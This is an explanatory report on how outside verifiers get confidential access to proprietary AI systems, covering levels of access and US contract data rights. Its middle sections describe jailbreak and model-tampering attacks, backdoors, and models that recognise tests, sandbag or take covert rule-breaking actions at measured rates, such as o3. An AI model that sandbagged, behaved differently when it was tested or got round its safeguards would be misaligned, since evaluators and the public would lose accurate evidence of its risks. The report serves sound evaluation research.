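# Confidential access for outside verifiers of proprietary AI systems

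## What each side must keep secret when outsiders verify a proprietary system

Confidential access lets an outside verifier examine software or an AI system that its developer keeps secret, then report on it to people who cannot examine it themselves. The verifier may be a government laboratory, an auditing firm, a university group or a non-profit. Customers, insurers and governments act on developers' claims about what their systems can do and how safe they are, and checking those claims usually requires unpublished material. AI systems are harder to verify because the verifier often has secrets too, mainly tests that are no longer useful once the developer has seen them.

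### Independent verification before AI

American defence and space programmes have long had outsiders check critical software, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification establishes that software matches its specification, and validation that it meets its operators' goals. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of the Space Shuttle's flight software, divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence means the verifiers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of it, and use their own tools or separately test any they share with the developer. Managerial independence means they answer to an organisation outside the developer's and decide for themselves what to examine and how. Financial independence means someone other than the developer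 controls their budget, so the developer cannot block an unwelcome inquiry by withholding money.

NASA set up its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in 1993, on recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. NASA engineers found faults in Shuttle and International Space Station software well into operations, even though the agency's best people had worked on it. *SWE-141*, a rule in NASA's software handbook, now requires IV&V for human spaceflight, for projects with lifetime costs above $1 billion and for some smaller projects. It bars any company associated with the developer from doing the work.

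The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the more removed verifiers are from the development team, the longer their findings take to reach it. Programmes therefore differ in how much they separate the two. For the Trident submarine, the Navy had one of its laboratories write the software and a separate one check it. Some contractors put a checking team under the same managers as the programmers, which the committee thought barely independent.

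AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly argues that outside evaluations of AI have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. But in IV&V, a customer commissions the software, pays the verifiers and can write access into the contract, whereas a company that sells an AI model to the public has no such customer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observed that outside evaluators worked by voluntary agreement, and that a developer who disliked their terms could walk away without penalty.

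### What there is to examine

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, has several parts. The weights are the learned numbers, often many billions, that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inference code runs the weights to turn an input into an output. The training data are the texts, human ratings and other material used to train the model. Safeguards include extra training to refuse harmful requests and separate filters that monitor traffic. The company also keeps internal records, such as test results, incident reports, accounts of how it used its computing power, and logs of the decision to release the model.

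Examining such a model differs from reading source code. Programmers write source code for a purpose, and a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to the lines that carry it out. A model's weights are set automatically in training, and a person who opens the file finds numbers without labels. Researchers can measure and alter what happens inside a running model, but they cannot predict everything it will do from the weights. Reviewers can read the inference code as they would any other code, but even a faultless review would teach them almost nothing about the model's behaviour. Verifiers therefore learn about a model mostly by running it on tests, and what they learn holds for the tests and conditions they tried.

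Outsiders who test a model need to keep their questions secret from its developer, who could otherwise train the next version on the answers. Code reviewers have less need for secrecy, because a developer who overhears their questions gains only a hint about where to fix the code.

### What the developer protects

The developer must first keep the model's weights secret. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who steals a copy can run it without the developer's help. The thief could be an outsider who breaks into the verifier's computers or a dishonest member of the verifier's staff. Developers rarely take that risk. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator who had received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable) to protect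 a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

Architecture and training methods matter more to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so even a description of a new method is worth money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, record the concern that a verifier who works for several developers might carry ideas between them. Some signals that look harmless also leak information. An attacker can work out details of a model's internal dimensions from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, can also help a rival. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported on a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such traces between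 models, which could make it cheaper for a rival to train an imitation.

Other secrets protect people outside the company. Customers' conversations contain personal data, and privacy law limits who the developer may show them to. A would-be misuser, perhaps a thief or an insider, could use a description of the safeguards to get around them, or might get answers about weapons from a version of the model without safeguards. Export controls may also forbid a developer to show some material to foreign nationals, even honest ones.

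Bucknall and colleagues also list secrets with less respectable motives, which a developer keeps from a verifier who is doing the job properly. A developer may hide its training data to defend itself against copyright claims. It may also obscure which version of a model is being tested, so that it can submit one version to the evaluators and sell another.

### What the verifier protects

The verifier's main asset is its unpublished test questions, which it usually needs to protect from the developer. Questions that pass through the developer's servers can accidentally end up in later training data, and the next model then scores well because it was trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite work by Xu and others, who found strong signs of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models, and later work by Schaeffer and others, who found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models.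 A developer could also misuse the questions deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tests, which would hide a dangerous ability, or to behave safely only on those tests.

Evaluators also need to keep their methods and scoring rules secret, so that developers can't raise their scores without improving their systems. For example, if a developer knows that an evaluator scores a filter only by the share of harmful items it catches, the developer can raise the score by making the filter flag more of everything. AISI, under its earlier name, wrote that it keeps details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

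Governments have another kind of secret, which they must keep from hostile states and weapon-makers, and therefore from company staff without clearance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this problem when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The agency's knowledge of what a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons looks like was classified, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. After a year of testing Claude models in a secure environment, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that permitted sharing, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. To check the filter, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran them through it and sent the results to the agency to validate. The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons queries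 and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Both sides kept their secrets, but this weakened the evidence somewhat. The artificial prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real traffic was more mixed, and in use the filter wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East.

### The case for mutual confidentiality

Under mutual confidentiality, the developer's assets stay hidden from the verifier and the verifier's tests stay hidden from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues, who call this mutual privacy, use sets to define the underlying conflict. The model owner $M$ has a private set $P_M$, the information it wants to keep from the evaluator, and a required set $R_M$, the information it may demand from the evaluator. The evaluator $E$ has corresponding sets $P_E$ and $R_E$. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, there is a privacy problem because the evaluator needs something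 the owner wants to hide. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also not empty, the problem is mutual. "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, such as an assurance that the evaluator is keeping within agreed limits.

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Evaluators need material that developers have reason to keep secret.
2. Evaluators have material of their own that developers must not see, yet developers want to watch what evaluators do.
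3. Current methods guard the developer's secrets and leave the evaluator with promises.
4. External evaluation of proprietary systems will therefore be unreliable until some method protects both.

Evaluators need more secret material to support ambitious claims than modest ones. Bucknall and colleagues concede that tests of behaviour do not strictly require access to a model's internals. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a team with only an ordinary interface could report after three weeks that it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. To estimate the most a model could do, the team would want a version without safeguards. To judge whether the company followed its own release rules, the team would want records and interviews. Evaluators often do not get this material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability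 Evaluations* (2026) describes inconsistent access, information that evaluators often cannot verify, and evaluators given days for work when weeks would be appropriate.

The developer's "reason to keep secret" deserves more suspicion than the notation implies, because $P_M$ contains whatever the owner wishes to hide, including copyright problems and swapped versions. An arrangement that protected all of it would protect misconduct. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by proposing that auditors should, as financial auditors do, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

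Volkswagen is the usual precedent for why evaluators need secrecy. Software in some of its cars recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen could not have done this without detailed knowledge of the procedure. An AI developer would find it easier, since the tests commonly run on its own machines. However, direct evidence that developers exploit outside evaluations in this way is more limited. The leakage studies concern contamination in general. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the protective software they used, cite no case of a developer training on a private test that it had hosted. They grant that contracts and no-logging rules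 have long kept such tests confidential, but they worry that an evaluator has to take this on trust. That worry is fair, because a single accidental leak would spoil the test without anyone outside knowing.

The other half of the second premise is less strict than it looks. A developer wants assurance that the evaluator stays within bounds and handles secrets carefully, but it doesn't need to know the evaluator's questions. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, and say the conflict arises because the obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator. The technical proposals in this field aim to provide the assurance without requiring the developer to watch, which would remove much of the conflict.

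Secrecy on the evaluator's side also has opponents. After an audit by the non-profit METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach in more detail. The National Academies' committee likewise thought the exchange between the two teams was the most valuable part of verification. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can help by giving more access and information, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. A second objection is that nobody can judge the quality of a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest creating a body to accredit evaluators, but this would depend on how well that body judges them.

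The third premise accurately described practice in early 2025. Evaluators mostly sent their questions through an interface that the developer ran, and could not check whether it kept a promise to delete them. So the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one. In one notable exception since then, Trask and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

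Some verifications may not need mutual confidentiality. A verifier who reads incident reports or interviews staff may have no test to hide, and one who writes new questions for every examination loses less if the developer keeps a copy. Mutual confidentiality becomes nearly indispensable when the same test must be reused for other companies or later models, and when the people relying on the result are unwilling to assume that the developer is honest.

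### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

Calling an arrangement "secure" means little unless one knows what it hides and from whom. A nondisclosure agreement lets the verifier see the developer's secrets but limits what the verifier may do with them. An interface may keep the model's weights from the verifier while exposing every test question to the developer.

What a verifier can conclude depends partly on whether the model it tests is the one customers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers often modify a model between the outside evaluation and the release. Unless the verifier repeats the tests on the released version, compares cryptographic fingerprints of the two versions, or takes some similar step, its finding applies only to the version it examined.

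Each way of protecting these secrets still requires trust in someone. A promise not to log requires trust in the developer. Bucknall and colleagues raise the option of a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, but then everyone must trust the intermediary. Enclaves shift much of the trust to the chip maker and the cloud provider. In the Gemini trial, Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that checked the hardware's signed statements. The evaluators also accepted some proprietary code that they could not inspect.

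## Levels of access and what each lets a verifier conclude

At the start of 2024, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models were publicly known to have little access beyond typing prompts and reading the replies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of what else a verifier might see and which tests each kind of access makes possible. They took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to material other than the model itself.

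### Four kinds of access

With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a set of test questions and to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. People can look for jailbreaks by hand, or a program can try variations and keep the ones that work best. A verifier can also develop an attack on a model with public weights and then try it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way.

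Grey-box access also gives a verifier some things the public does not get, such as reasoning traces, token probabilities or a version of the model without safeguards. A program that searches for jailbreaks can use the probabilities of tokens (words or pieces of words) to detect when a change of wording has made a forbidden answer more likely, even if the model still refuses. Testing a version without safeguards shows whether the model can do what it otherwise refuses to do.

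White-box access lets the verifier read or change the model's internals. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output, and gradients show how the result would shift after a slight change to an input or a weight. Attack programs use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt will help most, while a black-box search relies on trial and error. Verifiers can also alter activations, study what they represent, or fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. Strictly, white-box access includes permission to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for access that allows everything except copying, and they think a remote interface could provide it.

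Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation, internal test results and staff. It adds no new way to run the model, but it helps verifiers trace a problem to its cause and choose better tests. For example, researchers who went through widely used public training datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked.

Later writers draw the boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a taxonomy from January 2026, counts access to reasoning traces and to model versions without safeguards as black-box. It also counts fine-tuning as grey-box when the verifier only supplies the training examples. A reader told only that an evaluator had "black-box access" therefore cannot tell whether the evaluator got past the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues recommend that verifiers publish what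 access they had and which methods they used, which is more informative than any label.

### From access to assurance

The January 2026 taxonomy treats model access, information about the model and testing time separately. The information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model runs, and the developer's test results and safeguards. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with basic facts such as which topics the developer excluded from training. Level 2 adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the developer's test methods. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data. Levels 1 and 2 allow at least 20 working days for testing, and Level 3 allows more. The levels are one interpretation of what the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls "appropriate" access.

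In practice, outside evaluators' access fell short even of Level 1. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. White-box methods had worked well on open models, but no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one.

The same month, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels apply to a whole company, since an auditor who finds that the flagship model behaves well has learned little about a riskier model that staff use internally. Their cost estimates are rough.

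| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | An interface to several versions, with reasoning traces and token scores; a few internal records | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
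| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Deception that relies on compromised monitoring or on collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

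The levels differ most in how much dishonesty the auditor could detect. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one in use, and could then report that the company followed its own release rule for a particular model. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has since urged developers to host evaluators with employee-like access, which would let them see many of the records that AAL-2 requires.

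### The argument for going deeper

Advocates of deeper access rely on three premises: behavioural tests miss failures, models may recognise a test and behave better during it, and access to internals helps with both problems.

There is strong evidence that black-box tests miss failures. A verifier can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, since there are more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A verifier who gets a harmful answer knows that the model can produce one, but can't conclude from a run of harmless answers that untried prompts would also be safe. Backdoors are particularly hard to detect because a backdoored model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger that its maker chose. White-box methods often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, according to *AI Integrity* (2026).

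In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues measured how much prompting can miss. They tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, each trained to "unlearn" it. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with activations or weights, and scored each result on a multiple-choice test. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an unpublished prompt attack contributed by AISI on 60 versions.

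One unlearning method cut the model's score from 70 per cent to 26 per cent, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 per cent, so a verifier who relied on prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. The best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, so a verifier with true black-box access would have had fewer attacks available.

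All 65 versions in the experiment came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Fine-tuning also doesn't give a strict upper bound on what prompt attacks can achieve, since on the original model the best prompt attack scored 75 per cent and the best tampering attack 71. The result may matter less for a closed service. If nobody steals the weights and the company sells no fine-tuning, users cannot alter the model, and knowledge that only fine-tuning can recover may never reach them. Che and colleagues reply that tampering also helps to predict how a model will fare against prompts nobody has tried. When they added tampering results to a statistical model of the worst prompt attack, the correlation between prediction and outcome rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83. The case for fine-tuning access is much stronger where weights are public or could leak than where they are secure.

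Models may also recognize when they are being tested, which is a newer problem. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that does so may underperform on tests of dangerous ability, known as sandbagging, or present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers edited the model's reasoning traces to remove passages that treated the situation as a test, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A verifier with an ordinary interface could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

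A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated recognition. Anthropic used its own tools to measure its own model, and the unspoken rate depends on how accurately those tools interpret activations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognition in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

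With its test-related reasoning intact, o3 still took covert actions 13.2 per cent of the time, so the tests exposed bad behaviour but understated how common it was. This supports a weaker conclusion than Apollo Research's, which is that evaluators must assume models always recognise tests and that this always affects black-box results. A verifier should be most suspicious of a clean result, particularly one from a capable model on a test that looks artificial.

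Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access to a model's internals helps with auditing. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks, and varied how much of the model each probe could access. One task was to distinguish lies from honest answers in four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90, while probes given only 100 transcripts and access to one layer averaged 0.92. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so a developer might satisfy a verifier on this task without giving access to the whole model.

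In another of their tasks, the probe had to detect when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however much data they had, but probes given internal values did better. The models were small classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to large language models. But in those models too, a single output is probably easier to fake convincingly than many layers of matching activations.

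### What depth costs

Deeper access creates new secrets that could leak, such as a verifier's notes on how to defeat the model's filters. The developer also has to assign experienced staff to set up and supervise the work, and may not have them to spare. A thorough audit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is expensive too, because it takes a lot of computing.

*Expanding External Access* responds to such concerns with measures from other industries: accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the verifier does, supervised reading rooms and one staff member to coordinate the visit. Standard terms would also shorten negotiations. Casper and colleagues add that developers regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may carry more know-how to a rival than an auditor would. This is a fair reply about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring about dangerous answers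 from an unguarded model, which could harm the public in ways a lawsuit could not undo. Nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work for white-box audits of frontier models.

Black-box testing has advantages besides its low cost. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it works on any kind of model and shows how the system behaves in practice, whereas a fine-tuned copy is a different model from the one customers use. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when a verifier needs more.

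Goyal and colleagues found that, when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was large enough to use them. The gap between groups is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from them. For claims of this kind, a developer could reasonably keep the internals closed and offer more queries.

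### Access is not evidence

After leading developers committed in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, a different objection gained force, stated in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). A verifier may see everything and still use a poor test or draw a conclusion that the test does not support. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes asking of every evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports. For example, people often cite scores on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Validating Claims About AI*, 2025).

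Cotra (2026) thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Companies do not make structured claims about this risk that an outsider could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it learned in training to do well on such tests.

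The lie-detection experiment provides the best numerical evidence for this objection. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average fell to 0.67. On one of these, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Deeper access made detection of that kind of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details peculiar to the original lies. A verifier with full access who reported the 0.99 without checking other kinds of lie would therefore give a misleading result.

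Supporters of deeper access can accept all of this. Casper and colleagues claim that deeper access permits more scrutiny, and they call for verifiers to disclose their methods so that readers can judge the result. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test was meant to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. This would address Cotra's complaint that companies make no checkable claims, but it would not supply the missing methods. The objection does not favour shallow access either, because researchers need models on which to develop better methods.

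### One claim examined at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a beginner useful help with a hazardous task. One clear instance of such help refutes the claim, and black-box access may be enough to find it. The depth of access matters when tests find no such instance.

A verifier with black-box access to the public service might send 1,000 prompts and get no useful help. If a share $p$ of such prompts would succeed, the chance that $n$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$, so the verifier can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such prompts work. At a rate just below that, someone who tried a few hundred prompts would still have a good chance of success. The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the verifier's, and people seeking to misuse the system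 will look for unusual ones. The verifier can therefore conclude that ordinary attempts rarely or never succeed, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it.

With grey-box access, the verifier repeats the test on a version without safeguards. If that version helps, the developer's claim is false as worded, and the developer can say only that the safeguards prevent the help. If that version attempts the task and fails, and its reasoning traces contain real mistakes, the verifier has evidence that the model is unable to help. Token probabilities are a further check, because a model that repeatedly chooses a wrong answer while giving the right one nearly the same probability probably has some knowledge of the subject. The verifier could then report that the model failed without its safeguards under the prompting methods used, but could not exclude sandbagging (deliberate underperformance)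 or knowledge that the prompts failed to elicit.

White-box access lets the verifier fine-tune the model on related material, suppress its internal signals of test recognition, and run the questions again. If the model then succeeds, the verifier must work out whether the training uncovered the ability or taught it, and could compare the model with a similar one known to lack the knowledge. If the model still fails, the verifier can say that even someone who stole the weights would probably need more effort or skill than the verifier applied to get the ability out of the model. This is a much stronger finding than other levels of access allow, though it depends on how good the verifier is at fine-tuning.

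Outside-the-box access alone supports a weaker conclusion, mainly about what the developer did. Records might show that the developer filtered the relevant texts out of the training data and that its own specialists failed to get help from the model. They cannot show that the model is unable to help, since it may have pieced the knowledge together from texts that passed the filter. Records are more useful alongside tests, because they can reveal that the released product has a search tool the tested version lacked, or that the developer's team succeeded with a method the verifier had not tried. A verifier with every kind of access could report that the strongest methods it knew, applied for a stated time to the released version, failed to produce useful help. It still could not conclude that the model is unable to help, because a better method might succeed.

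## Government rights in contractor software and the nondisclosure terms for its reviewers

A US agency that wants an outside team to examine a contractor's code needs a contract that gives it a copy of the code and a licence to show that copy to others. The contractor normally keeps ownership. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, the US Defense Department's current rules, the government receives an irrevocable licence and the contractor keeps every right that the licence does not grant. Lawyers call the government's rights in the code its data rights.

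The licence is of little use to an agency without a copy of the code. DoD therefore tells contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, to list in each contract the software the company must deliver. If they leave something out, a deferred-ordering clause lets them ask for software produced under the contract until at least three years after the government accepts the finished work. The clause does not cover software the company already had.

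### Rules in the middle of a rewrite

US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and DoD supplements it with the DFARS. In 2025 the government began to rewrite both. Agencies quickly adopted the new text through "class deviations", under which contracting officers use it instead of the published regulations. The FAR Council, which maintains the FAR, then began formal rulemaking. On 18 September 2026 it proposed new versions of Part 9, on contractor qualifications, and Part 27, on patents, data and copyrights. Comments were due by 19 October, and the Council gave no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* warns that a company may therefore hold some contracts under the original FAR, others under the deviations and eventually others under the final rules.

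Older defence contracts use DFARS 252.227-7013 for technical data and 252.227-7014 for software. Under DoD's deviation, in effect since 1 February 2026, a single clause, 252.227-7989, covers both. Clause 252.227-7994, on what a contractor may do with another company's restricted material, replaces 252.227-7025.

### Who paid for the code

The government's licence depends mainly on who paid to develop the software. If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights, which means it may use, change and disclose the code for any purpose and let anyone else do the same.

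If the government and the company both paid to develop the software, the government gets government-purpose rights. Its own staff may use the code without restriction. It may share the code with outsiders only for government purposes, which include competitive bidding for later contracts and exclude commercial use. These limits usually last five years after the contract is signed, unless the parties negotiate a different period. After that, the government has unlimited rights.

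If the company paid for all of the software's development and does not sell it commercially, the government gets restricted rights. The government may run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and make modifications. It may show the code to outside contractors only for certain purposes, such as correcting faults, making emergency repairs or helping the government manage and oversee a programme. An independent reviewer would usually get access for the last of these purposes.

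Limited rights are the equivalent for privately funded technical data, such as engineering drawings. The agency may use the data internally but needs the owner's permission to release them, except for emergency repairs, for support contractors who advise the government, and for some evaluations by foreign governments.

Commercial software, broadly software that a company sells or licenses to the public, has separate rules. NASA's *SWE-218*, a page of the agency's software handbook, quotes the relevant section, FAR 12.212, as it stood before the rewrite. Agencies accept the vendor's customary public licence, provided it is lawful and meets their needs. They generally cannot require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, which for most products includes the source code. The rewrite also removed FAR 52.227-19, an optional clause setting out minimum rights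 in commercial software, according to a list from OPM, the government's personnel office. Agencies now have to negotiate more of these terms themselves.

The main civilian clause on data rights, FAR 52.227-14, provides for unlimited, limited and restricted rights but has no separate category for mixed funding. A civilian agency that pays for part of a module therefore has more to settle in the contract.

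DoD applies the funding test to the smallest practicably separable part of the software, which may be a single subroutine. Overhead costs that a company spreads across its business count as private money. A company that spends more than the agreed price on a fixed-price contract cannot count the excess as private money to claim mixed funding. The rules set no minimum share for mixed funding, so the government gets the same licence whether the company paid a tenth of a module's cost or nine tenths.

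The government gets unlimited rights in some material no matter who paid for the software, including the user manuals that a contract requires and the results of tests that it specifies. But DoD counts algorithms, flow charts and design details as part of the software, so they carry the same restrictions as the code, and a reviewer who isn't allowed to see the code won't find them in the manuals.

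### From the contractor's markings to the reviewer's promise

The company must attach to its bid a list of the software it intends to deliver with restrictions, and it cannot win the contract if it fails to correct a missing or faulty list. On delivery, it marks the restricted items with a standard notice. If the notice is missing, the government may presume that it can release the software freely. The company has six months to ask for a correction, but the contracting officer should refuse if unmarked copies have already left the government without restrictions.

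A notice does not prove that the restriction is valid. The company must keep records to justify it, and the contracting officer may challenge it on reasonable grounds. Wanting more rights isn't a reasonable ground, so an agency that needs them for a review has to negotiate. Civilian agencies can return or ignore data with unauthorised markings after giving the company a chance to justify the markings. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* describes a pending proposal for a separate procedure under the procurement integrity rules.

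Before a defence agency gives restricted code to an outsider, the recipient must sign DoD's use and nondisclosure agreement. An attachment identifies the material and states what the recipient may do with it. For restricted software, the agreement:

- limits use to a named government contract, and forbids the recipient to enhance, decompile or reverse-engineer the software;
- requires the recipient to tell the owner promptly what it has received or will receive, when, where and from which government office;
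- requires security measures against accidental disclosure;
- requires the recipient to destroy every copy within 30 days of the agreement's end date and tell the owner that it has done so.

A contractor whose government contract already contains clause 252.227-7994 does not need to sign the form.

DoD has special rules for "covered Government support contractors", companies whose main task is to give the government independent and impartial advice on managing and overseeing a programme. A company that the government hires for independent verification (IV&V) would normally qualify, provided it is not affiliated with the programme's main contractor, that contractor's direct subcontractors or a direct competitor of either. It may then see restricted software without the owner's permission, though the owner learns of the review. Because the affiliation test concerns corporate ties, it would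 not by itself stop a company from reviewing two rivals' code one after the other. The owners would then depend on the reviewer to keep what it learned from each separate.

Civilian procurement traditionally handled this problem through agreements between companies. Under FAR 9.505-4, a contractor that gains access to other companies' proprietary information must sign an agreement with each of them to protect the information and use it only for the purpose for which it was supplied. The contracting officer collects copies. NASA's *Contractor Access to Confidential Information* (2003) explains why this became unworkable. After years of staff cuts, NASA was hiring companies for work that only civil servants had done, including safety and quality assurance. A company hired to close out old contracts might open hundreds of files, each involving several subcontractors that had their own subcontractors,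 and would have needed an agreement with every company. NASA waived the requirement, and its *Obtaining access to sensitive information* shows that the waiver was still in its regulations in 2025.

NASA replaced the agreements with two contract clauses and kept both in its *Class Deviation from Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Part 37* (2025). Clause 1852.237-73 goes into all NASA solicitations and contracts, and a company that bids or performs under it agrees that NASA may show the company's sensitive information to NASA's service contractors. Under clause 1852.237-72, those service contractors may use the information only for the contracted work and may not use it to improve their position in another competition. They must restrict it to employees who need it, train those employees, get a written affirmation from each one, monitor compliance and report breaches.

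The service contractor must also follow a plan for avoiding conflicts of interest, which becomes part of its contract. Until December 2025, NASA's regulations required bidders to submit a preliminary analysis of possible conflicts and the contracting officer to review the winner's full plan for weaknesses. The 2025 deviation dropped both requirements, but the clause still requires the contractor to follow its plan. NASA is moving useful guidance that the law does not require into a companion guide, so officers may still review plans.

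The general rules on conflicts of interest are also unsettled. In January 2025 the FAR Council proposed to define three kinds of conflict, which were unequal access to information (as when a company reads a rival's code and then bids against it), impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. The Council had also proposed moving these rules to Part 3, but Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the rewritten Part 3 did not include the change. Part 3 does require contractors to get a signed nondisclosure agreement from each employee covered by its rules on personal conflicts, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*.

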